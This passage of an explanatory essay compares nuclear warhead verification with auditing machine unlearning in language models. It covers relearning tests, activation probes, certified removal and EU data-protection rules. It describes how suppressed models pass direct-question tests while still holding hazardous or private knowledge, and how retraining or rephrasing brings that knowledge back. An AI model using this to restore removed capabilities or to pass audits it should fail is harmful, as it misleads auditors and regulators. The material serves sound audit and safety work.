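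The preload also has to vary randomly around 3,000, as a real neutron count would. If the owner loaded exactly 3,000 counts every time, only the 2,000 from the warhead would fluctuate, and over many tests the inspector would find a spread of about 45 instead of 71. She could then square 45 to get the secret number, roughly 2,000.

A better fake might add 2,100 counts, which is 100 too many. That excess is 1.4 times the spread, so the fake could pass at this pixel. A longer exposure that collects 25 times as many counts would catch it. The agreed total would then be 125,000, with a spread of about 354, and the fake's excess would be 2,500, or about seven times the spread.

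The owner could also cheat by preloading 2,600 counts, so that the false item's 2,400 brought the total to exactly 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector has the owner prepare two sets of detectors, then chooses at random which set goes behind the item and which goes behind a reference warhead. If the doctored set goes behind the reference warhead, the pixel reads 4,600 instead of 5,000, which reveals the fraud. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of passing one round, but only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

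*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, interprets a uniform grey result as a 50% probability that the objects are identical. More accurately, an owner who cheats has a 50% chance of going undetected in that round. The probability that the objects match also depends on how likely the owner was to cheat.

Researchers have tested parts of this in the laboratory. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with detectors that contain tiny droplets of superheated liquid, which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. These detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The researchers confirmed that two objects were identical without recording their shape or composition, but they did not use real warheads.

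A neutron image can miss a substitute that has the right shape but the wrong isotopes. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes using slower neutrons, because each isotope absorbs these at characteristic energies. The paper's simulations suggested that an inspector could check whether a hollow sphere of fissile material matches a reference sphere while learning very little else about either. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested the idea experimentally.

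The 2017 paper leaves open what happens when two genuine warheads differ slightly, as manufactured objects do. If the test is too sensitive, a real warhead could fail it, and the mismatch would reveal something about the design to the inspector. A less sensitive test lets better fakes pass.

The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What the inspector compares the item with | What might wrongly pass | What has to be trusted |
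|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute check | Agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium | A heavy enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium | The box and its lights |
| Template check | A recording of a reference warhead | A copy that matches in everything measured | The box, the recording and the reference warhead |
| Zero-knowledge radiograph | A reference warhead, using preloaded detectors | An object that stops neutrons in the same way | The reference warhead and the random choice of detectors |

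### Warheads that nobody declares

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly, and a government declared 1,000 warheads but owned 1,100. Inspectors could authenticate all 1,000, watch technicians dismantle them, and write an entirely accurate report, and the government would still have 100 warheads. A ban on tests, which officials relied on to deal with hidden INF missiles, would not help, because both countries already maintain their warheads without nuclear explosive tests.

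Inspectors can check that a particular place holds no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, staged an exercise at Menzingen in Switzerland under an imaginary agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites near certain military bases. According to UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), the inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that items were non-nuclear, and the organisers arranged satellite pictures of the site. Some of the equipment irradiated the items instead of only measuring their natural radiation, which helps detect uranium because it emits few neutrons of its own. Checking for the absence of weapons avoids exposing design secrets, since there should be no warhead to measure, but it can clear only the sites that inspectors visit.

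In 1992, von Hippel proposed starting with full declarations of warheads and fissile material. Each side would attach tags and seals to the other's warhead containers in storage and check them at the dismantling plant to make sure nobody had swapped the contents on the way. The recovered material would go into separate, guarded stores. Both countries would also stop making plutonium and uranium for weapons, under inspection. He estimated that IAEA-style inspections of civilian nuclear plants in both countries would cost about $100 million a year.

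The declaration itself is hard to check. Intelligence is of limited help because the American estimate of Russia's shorter-range warheads is so wide that a declaration of 1,200 would seem as plausible as one of 1,800.

Von Hippel suggested checking the declarations against production records and the results of what he called "nuclear archeology". Scientists can sample the permanent parts of an old reactor to estimate how much plutonium it made over its lifetime. They then subtract the plutonium the country has declared, used up in tests or thrown away as waste, to see whether any is missing.

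Small errors in estimating how much plutonium a country has made could hide many warheads. If scientists put the total at 100 tonnes, give or take 2%, two tonnes could be missing without anyone noticing. At four kilograms each, that is enough for 500 warheads, more than the United States has on all its land-based missiles.

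## Testing whether unlearning removed knowledge or only blocked a route to it

An auditor can examine an unlearned model more closely than any inspector could a warhead, because the developer can give her a complete copy. She still cannot tell what the model knows by inspecting its weights, so she has to run tests.

She would normally start with the easiest test, which is to ask the model direct questions about the unlearned material. She then rephrases the questions, probes the model's internal activity, and finally retrains the model on related facts to check whether other facts come back. She can stop as soon as the knowledge turns up. Until then, each test rules out one access route, and she can try the next.

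### Direct questions

The auditor first compares the model's accuracy on the targeted material before and after unlearning. The tests are often multiple-choice, so she also needs the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. If accuracy has fallen from 70% to 27%, anyone who asks the same questions in the same way will get answers barely better than guesses.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider blocking a route to the knowledge enough for copyrighted text, where the worry is that a model will reproduce a passage word for word. For hazardous knowledge, they want a model equivalent to one retrained without the material. They surveyed research up to mid-2026 and found that none of the families of methods they reviewed met that standard.

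Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used set of biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

A more serious problem, as in the hospital example, is a suppressed model that answers like an ignorant one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages. This reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ, almost to zero.

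Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 small weight updates. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division. Direct questions would not have revealed the difference, because all three models gave nearly the same answers before the retraining.

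### Rephrased questions

The auditor next changes the wording, format or language of the questions, or adds a few solved examples before them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an early method for unlearning the Harry Potter books. Other researchers could still extract information from the model, in some cases just by changing the format of the questions. RMU, a later method that disrupts the model's internal activity on an unwanted subject, withstood many automated attacks but not some prompts people wrote by hand.

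Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn facts written as plain sentences, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Unlearning that only stopped the model from completing those sentences would have failed this test.

A pass shows that the block does not depend on one wording, but it is weak evidence of removal because the auditor cannot try every possible prompt.

### Probing the model's internal activity

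While a model processes a question, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The auditor can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from them. If the probe succeeds on questions it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the answer, even if the model never gives that answer.

The knowledge may still be in the weights even if the probe fails to find it. Deeb and Roger point out that probes scored poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though the right prompts could still extract the knowledge. The model's activations during an ordinary question may not contain a fact that another prompt, or a little retraining, would bring out.

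Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into word predictions. At each layer, they checked whether the right answer ranked higher than a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge should rank the right answer higher about half the time. After a common unlearning method, the figure was only about 20% in some of the later layers. Reversing the choices in those layers would pick the right answer about 80% of the time, so a score well below chance can be a sign of knowledge.

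They also estimated how much each neuron, meaning a single activation value, contributed to the right answer:

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's value and P is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The second term is the rate at which P changes as h rises. If h is 2 and P rises by 0.05 for each unit of h, the contribution is 0.1. A negative contribution means the neuron makes the right answer less likely.

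If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the positive contributions should have shrunk. Yang and colleagues found that these changed less than the negative ones, which grew. Their explanation is that unlearning mostly left the knowledge in place and added neurons that work against it. That is plausible, but these contributions are approximations, and a developer could not use them alone to show that the knowledge was removed.

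### Relearning on related facts

For the last test, the auditor needs a set of unlearned facts that cannot be inferred from one another. She splits them at random, retrains the model on one part and tests it on the rest. If the unlearning added a general block on the subject, retraining on some of the facts may remove the block on all of them.

Deeb and Roger, who developed this version of the test, began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the answer. If U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the developer has removed the fact when

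I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the answer from the weights. It is zero only if the same weights would have been equally likely had the organization been founded in 1949. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in.

The auditor can express the result as a recovered share:

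recovered share = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model scored 70% originally, 27% after unlearning and 65% after relearning. The share of lost points that relearning recovered is (65 − 27) / (70 − 27), or 38 / 43, which is about 88%.

This result suggests that the unlearning failed, but the retraining may also have raised the score by teaching the model something about the held-out facts or making it better at this type of question. The auditor therefore gives the same retraining to a control, a similar model that never saw the data. If the control reaches 35%, the unlearned model scored 30 points higher after identical training, most likely because knowledge remained in its weights. With 200 test questions, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

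If the control had reached 63%, the recovered share would still be 88%, but the gap would be only 2 points and the retraining could explain almost the whole result.

The recovered share can also mislead when unlearning pushes accuracy below chance. If accuracy on four-option questions drops from 70% to 10% and then rises to 25%, the formula gives a recovered share of 25%, even though the model is doing no better than guessing.

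Unlearning may also damage a model so badly that it cannot relearn much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the Adaptive-RMU version regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. The auditor should therefore check that the model still works on other subjects before concluding that it resists relearning.

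Even a pass against a good control leaves some doubt. Deeb and Roger note that unlearning might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts would not bring back the others.

### From Deeb and Roger to the 2026 experiments

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used several sets of facts the model had learned in its original training, including the years of major twentieth-century events. In each test they retrained the model on 628 facts and held out 157. They reported recovery rates of at least 88% when the unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact.

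Their "recovery rate" is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it differs from the recovered share defined above. In the invented case, if the original model scored 70% after retraining, their rate would be 65 / 70, or 93%. The control, which never had the knowledge, would get 35 / 70, or 50%. Their 88% therefore does not mean that 88% of the lost accuracy returned.

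They also checked whether the test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model random birthdays for invented people, training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, a recovered share of 76%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining.

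In a more ordinary test with birthdays, two of the three methods did well, with recovery rates below 35%. Their accuracy after retraining must therefore also have been below 35%, close to the control's. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to reverse than facts from the original training. An auditor should be wary of a developer who demonstrates unlearning only on facts the model has just been taught.

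Yang and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models, the three-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. They made each model unlearn facts about celebrities, retrained it on a tenth of those facts and tested it on the rest. They left out any question that the unlearned model had answered correctly by chance, so accuracy started at 0%. They also taught each model facts about made-up authors, made it unlearn them, and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct text. The table gives the results for Llama, with recovered shares calculated from the published scores.

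| Unlearning method | Celebrities, after relearning | Authors, after unlearning | Authors, after relearning | Recovered share, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 19% | 49% | 41% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 19% | 45% | 37% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 88% | 97% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 18% | 32% | 19% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted material. Gradient difference does the same while also training on material the model should keep. SSIUU, the researchers' own method, limits the growth of neurons that work against the right answer, and it resisted relearning best in both tests. RMU did better than gradient ascent on facts about celebrities but far worse on facts about authors, so a result on one kind of fact may not carry over to another.

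The celebrity questions had three options, so a model that made fresh guesses would get about 33% right. Gradient ascent's 68% is well above that, but SSIUU's 15% is not evidence of recovery. The comparison also lacks a model that never learned the facts. The samples may have been small, since some published percentages match simple fractions (for example, 68.42% is 13 out of 19).

Yang and colleagues also retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. For Qwen unlearned with gradient ascent, accuracy returned to 64%. For Llama, accuracy did not exceed a third with any method, so the Llama results are weak evidence that harmless retraining restores knowledge.

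Other experiments support the idea. *BLUR* (2025) reports that relearning raised scores on the unlearned material for all three methods tested, even when the relearning text had little to do with the subject. Closely related text had a larger effect, while meaningless filler could raise scores slightly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not contain it, and attributed the recovery to syntax. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary business purpose might therefore restore some of the knowledge by accident.

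### A control that changed the verdict

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied models that sort pictures into classes. Retraining such a model without one class takes little compute, so a retrained model can serve as a proper control. They took models that had unlearned a class and adjusted only the final layer, using artificial data points generated inside the model. This step used no real pictures, so it could not have taught the model what the forgotten class looked like.

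They also had to make sure that the model was not simply putting every picture in the forgotten class. Their score therefore combines R, the share of accuracy kept on the other classes, and F, the gain on the forgotten class:

relearning score = 2RF / (R + F)

If accuracy on the other classes drops by 4 points and accuracy on the forgotten class rises by 95 points, R is 0.96, F is 0.95 and the score is about 0.95. If accuracy on the forgotten class does not rise, the score is zero.

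The next table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class after relearning, for a standard type of image model on three image datasets. Before relearning, none of these averages was above 4%.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, retrained without the class | 33% | 47% | 39% |
| SCRUB | 33% | 75% | 36% |
| Bad Teacher | 96% | 97% | 44% |
| DELETE | 95% | 61% | 34% |

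On CIFAR-10, the original model averaged 95% accuracy on each class before unlearning, so SCRUB's recovered share is about 35%. The control recovered just as much without ever having seen the class, presumably because features that help a model recognise other classes also help with the missing one. Without the control, an auditor would probably conclude that a third of the knowledge had survived SCRUB. Bad Teacher and DELETE recovered almost everything, far more than the control.

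SCRUB did much worse on CIFAR-100, where it finished 28 points above the control. On TinyImageNet it finished slightly below the control in this test, which uses artificial data. But when the researchers used five real pictures of the forgotten class instead, SCRUB reached 59% and the control only 4%. An auditor who ran only the first test would have passed the model, even though the second shows that its knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

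### Methods that resist relearning better

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to never train on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. They tested for that knowledge with questions designed as a harmless proxy. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

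The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text. Existing methods applied after training typically withstood no more than a few dozen or a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not bring out the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's handling of harmful material.

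Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. An auditor should therefore separately record answers the model gives when supplied with a document, because they show that it can use the document, not that it already had the knowledge.

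Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot repair an existing model, and a crude filter will discard some harmless biology text. O'Brien and colleagues tested only fairly small models that were weaker than other open models of similar size. They think filtering works better for precise facts than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up without special knowledge.

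Lee and colleagues start with a model that already has the knowledge. They suppress that knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns the behaviour the developer wants to keep, but most of the hidden knowledge stays in the old weights.

To save computing, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

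new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

The weights do not change when α is 0, and the copy starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α made the models harder to retrain on the forgotten material, but repairing them took more computing. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning of full retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% as much computing. Developers had to label only 0.01% of the original training data as wanted or unwanted, instead of all of it.

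That saves a lot of labelling but only a modest amount of computing, and treating a large model would still be very expensive. The best results also came from small models trained for the experiment. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters, the treatment improved resistance but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this is because they could distil on only a tiny amount of text compared with Gemma's original training data.

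Some methods that need less compute also look promising. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a change that makes existing unlearning methods focus on minor components of a model's internal representations. Among models with almost the same accuracy after unlearning, the changed method consistently left less knowledge to recover from held-out facts. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that, for a model that handles both pictures and text, accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of the forgotten visual data. These results are better than most, but resisting one relearning test does not establish removal, as SCRUB's results show.

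### Can any model be taught anything?

A developer whose model fails may object that any model can learn anything with enough training. The objection is fair when the auditor retrains the model on the test material. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that did very well in ordinary unlearning tests but did worse when the researchers retrained the model on the same data it had unlearned. The retraining may have recovered some knowledge that was still in the model and taught it some again from scratch, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

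The objection is much weaker for held-out facts that are independent of the others. Training a model on other people's random birthdays doesn't teach it when another person was born. If the model then gives that person's birthday far more often than a model that never saw the data, the new training is a poor explanation.

Independence is harder to arrange for skills. A model that practises enough multiplication problems will be able to solve new ones, just as a person would. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not suit a broad ability such as writing code. The auditor can still compare how fast the unlearned model and the control learn, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean.

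Relearning speed means little without that comparison. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring resistance by how long relearning takes, and tests the idea on image models. A long delay might mean the knowledge is gone, or that the developer has made the model hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to slow fine-tuning and recovered the knowledge after trying a wide range of training settings. An auditor who tries only one setting could therefore pass a model that still has the knowledge.

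The objection is reasonable when the purpose is to prevent misuse. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think good training data may be harder to obtain, and note that the benchmark they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Even after the knowledge is removed, an attacker with the data and computing power can teach it to the model again.

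## Deciding what an unlearning certificate may say

An auditor who has finished these tests still has to decide what she can sign. The word "unlearned" on a certificate could mean any of the following:

- The developer has closed named access routes.
- The influence of named records is gone from the model.
- The capability is gone, and restoring it would be costly.

A route claim needs test results for every route on the list, both from the model and from a control that never had the knowledge. A record claim needs either a model retrained without the records or a mathematical proof that the unlearning method comes close to such retraining, with evidence that the developer followed the method. It also needs a thorough search for the records, because a letter the hospital overlooked in a second folder would still influence the model. A capability claim needs relearning tests on the model and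 a control across a range of training settings, and an estimate of what it would cost an outsider to teach the model the subject.

The estimate of how hard it is to restore the capability matters even if the developer has removed the knowledge completely. If a model that never had the knowledge can learn the subject in an afternoon from free textbooks, the capability is still easy to restore.

The best control for a record claim is a model retrained without the records, but a developer who can train such a model should usually release it and retire the original. Most auditors will have to use an approximate control, such as a similar model trained on other data, and the certificate should describe that control.

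### What certified removal proves

Researchers have a precise version of the record claim. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined it for one training record, and *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) states it for a set of records. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the model sees the data, so the same data can produce many different models. Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R the model that retraining without the records would produce. The method achieves certified removal if, for any set S of possible models,

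P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in S) + δ

P(R is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stricter guarantee, and if both are zero, unlearning and retraining are equally likely to produce a model in any given set.

S could be the set of all models that name one patient's diagnosis when a nurse asks for it. If a retrained model would do so by luck 2% of the time, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, then the unlearned model can do so at most 1.105 × 2% + 0.1%, or 2.3% of the time, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. The other inequality sets a minimum of 1.7%. The minimum is useful because a model that conspicuously avoids the right answer also reveals it.

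The value of ε is easier to judge as a guessing game. Someone receives one model, with even odds that it came from unlearning or from retraining, and has to say which. The error bounds in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) imply that nobody can be right more often than

(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

When δ is tiny, the limit is 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for an ε of 1 and 95% for an ε of 3. A certificate with an ε of 3 therefore proves very little, although the two models may be more alike than the bound guarantees.

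Guo and colleagues showed how to meet the definition for linear classifiers, which sort items by adding up weighted features. To delete a record, the developer makes one calculated adjustment that removes most of the record's influence. The small error that remains could still reveal something about the record, so the developer must hide it with random noise added during the original training. The method therefore does not work on a model trained without that noise.

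A model's weights can be close to those retraining would produce and still reveal deleted data. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model gives one feature a weight of exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight to, say, 0.001, an observer can still tell that the record was there.

The errors also add up over repeated deletions. In the worst case, they grow in proportion to the number of deletions. With the same noise, a guarantee with an ε of 0.01 for deleting one patient's data would then weaken to an ε of 1 after 100 such deletions. A certificate should state how many deletions came before it.

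*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a way of updating the model, paired with a "certificate of unlearning", which can be a proof of this kind. The proof is about the method, and its probabilities cover every model the method might have produced, so an auditor cannot confirm them by testing the one model she has. She has to check that the developer followed the method as written, much as an INF inspector confirmed that crews had completed the elimination procedures.

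Few of these proofs apply to large language models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers developed nearly all such methods for models with a narrow set of outputs, such as classifiers, and that the methods need a great deal of compute at the scale of generative AI. Other methods organise the original training so that later retraining takes less compute, so nobody can apply them to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. A developer who wants to make a record claim about a language model will usually have to retrain it.

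### Why removing records can leave the capability

Certified removal can't guarantee more than retraining without the removed data would achieve. Suppose 1,000 documents in the training data explain a technique and the developer removes 50 of them. Even if ε and δ are both zero, the model can still learn the technique from the other 950.

The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the licensed images included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like him. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about safety. A high school chemistry course contains enough information to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing the whole subject would also remove a lot of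 harmless knowledge.

This also affects personal data. If a user gives the model a patient's age and address, it may correctly infer her illness from what it learned about similar patients. The hospital could truthfully certify that her own letters had no influence on that answer, but this might not reassure her.

Deleting one person's record can also expose someone else's. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a median in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a clinic has five patients aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and publishes their median age, 40. The 60-year-old then withdraws, and the clinic recalculates the median, using the lower of the two middle values. It publishes 30, another patient's exact age.

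Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task in which an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by having those records deleted one at a time. They designed the task to make their point, and say that some existing algorithms can be justified under the stricter definition they propose. Still, a developer who lets outsiders compare the model before and after each deletion risks exposing everyone's data.

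Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, found that formal guarantees need not extend to slightly altered versions of the unlearned data. They took pictures that an image classifier was supposed to have unlearned and changed them by amounts too small for a person to notice. The unlearned model sometimes recognised an altered picture that a retrained model did not. At a low level of alteration, this "residual knowledge" affected over 7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures to be forgotten.

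The result is consistent with the definition, which covers any set of models, including all those that recognise a particular altered picture. The guarantee holds for a picture chosen in advance. But someone with the finished model can search for a picture on which it differs from a retrained model, and the guarantee can be weaker for pictures found that way.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a proof that such disagreements are inevitable, but with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, it guarantees only about a 0.02% probability of one. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, which seems strange for models that are supposed to be nearly alike.

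The experiments are more persuasive, but they covered only image classifiers. Hsu and colleagues tested eight earlier methods on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and identify only one, noisy gradient descent, as having a formal guarantee. The 7% figure is therefore not a failure rate for certified methods, but it gives an auditor a good reason to include altered inputs in her tests, and to disclose it if she left them out.

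### How far the missile comparison holds

Bogen and colleagues compare generative models with personal computers and the internet, which are also hard to restrict to harmless uses. They do not make the comparison with missile treaties, so it needs its own justification. The table lists the parts that correspond.

| Nuclear weapons | Machine unlearning |
|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | Access route |
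| Warhead | Knowledge in the weights |
| Stored fissile material | Training data that the developer keeps |
| New production of fissile material | Public sources of the same knowledge |
| Ban on producing and testing new missiles | Limits on fine-tuning and retraining |
| Signed elimination record | Unlearning certificate |

The row on new production helps a developer decide whether removal is worthwhile. In 1988 the White House argued that destroying warheads would achieve little while both sides could make more. Removing a subject that any university library covers likewise achieves little, because a user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt. Removing a patient's diagnosis from the weights achieves more, because the diagnosis may exist nowhere outside the hospital's letters and an outsider can't easily replace it.

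The comparison fails in several other ways. For example, crews physically destroyed the INF missiles, whereas suppression destroys nothing. A suppressed route is more like a converted B-52, because a little retraining often seems enough to reopen it.

The negotiators could also list every type of missile they wanted to ban, but nobody can list every prompt that might extract a fact from a model. A certificate can therefore describe the routes the auditor tested, but it can't show that there are no others.

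Copying is a bigger problem. Every extra warhead needs several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, and inspectors can at least try to find out whether any is missing. A developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, without using up any material that an auditor could look for. A certificate for one file is not evidence about a copy on another server.

The most serious failure is for a certificate not to mention the original checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from before unlearning. A government that kept its warheads still had to replace the missiles. A developer that keeps the original checkpoint has the equivalent of a complete armed missile, because it can restore the capability by loading a file. If the certificate doesn't mention the checkpoint, a reader cannot tell whether restoring the capability would take months or a few minutes.

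### When closing a route is enough

A narrow certificate can still be useful. The treaty's defenders pointed out in 1988 that a warhead is hard to use without a missile, and knowledge in a model is similarly hard to use without a way to extract it. If users can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, and cannot fine-tune it or obtain its weights, they can't run a relearning test, so its result is little guide to what they could do. Good evidence on direct and rephrased questions then covers most of what an ordinary user could try, provided the tests also include supplied documents if the service accepts them.

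For some purposes, such as copyright, people also care mainly about the model's output. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on requests to remove links from Google's search results. The court required Google to hide the links from users in the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. A regulator might take a similar view of some models and ask whether the developer made reasonable efforts and how hard it is to extract what remains.

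A route claim is a poor answer to a person who objects to the training itself. If the hospital had no right to use a patient's letters, making the model refuse to discuss her doesn't correct that. A narrow certificate also helps little once the developer has published the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and the developer can no longer place a filter between the model and the user.

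The developer's own staff are also a problem, because they have the weights even if customers do not. A narrow certificate is therefore only as reliable as the developer's control over anything that could reopen the route.

The developer should first list every copy of the original checkpoints, including backups, versions saved during training and copies held by customers or partners, and then delete them or lock them away under someone else's supervision. The list should also include other models trained on the original's outputs, since they may contain the same knowledge. START I is a modest precedent, because it required spare missiles to stay at declared sites.

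The developer may have to keep the training data. A hospital, for example, can't discard medical records just because it has stopped training a model on them, but it can exclude them from future training and record who has access to them. An output filter may also keep information in the system after it has been removed from the model, because a filter that blocks a cartoon character has to be able to recognise him.

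Fine-tuning a model on even harmless data may bring back unlearned knowledge, so the developer can refuse to let customers fine-tune it or have the auditor test each new version before anyone uses it. The auditor should also record a hash of the certified weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if the weights do. The hash would serve the same purpose as the unique identifier that START I inspectors read from a missile.

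An INF elimination record needed no expiry date because a crushed missile could not be restored. But a model may regain knowledge it has unlearned, and someone may publish a better way to test for that knowledge. The certificate should require new tests at fixed intervals and after any change to the weights or to who can use them, and it should expire unless the auditor renews it.

### What regulators ask for now

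The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, says this is one of the rights that people exercise most often (notice reproduced in Europrivacy's *EDPB identifies challenges hindering the full implementation of the right to erasure*). According to Bogen and colleagues, it is still an open question whether the right extends to models trained on the data, though researchers often assume that it does.

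The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions for a model to count as anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply to it. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

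Evidence from queries alone is therefore not enough to support a claim of anonymity. Regulators may accept different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and a public one that anybody can attack. But under the opinion they should also consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure, so a developer can't assume that the weights will stay secret.

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so an average score is not enough. If a model scored no better than chance across 1,000 patients but revealed one patient's full history to anyone who asked, the average would barely change. An auditor should also report the worst result for any individual and compare it with the worst result from the control, because some individual results will look bad by chance.

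The EDPB also writes in its opinion that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". That is a good standard for any route claim, including those that don't involve personal data.

Some models can't qualify as anonymous. The opinion gives the example of a model designed to answer questions about specific people in its training data. A hospital model that helps staff look up patients would be in this group, however well it had unlearned the few who asked to be removed.

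Developers still have a strong incentive to claim anonymity. The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but can then show that the model is anonymous, the original breach should not affect the model's later use. National regulators are supposed to examine such claims case by case, using the developer's documentation. If a claim fails, the penalty can be severe. Bogen and colleagues note that regulators sometimes seek the deletion of an entire model.

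In July 2026 the board adopted two more sets of guidelines. Under the guidelines on anonymisation, the test is whether anyone can single out a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person, and the answer depends on the context (Icelandic Data Protection Authority, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*, 2026). These guidelines also take account of a September 2025 ruling on anonymous data by the EU's Court of Justice (IDPC, the Maltese regulator, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026).

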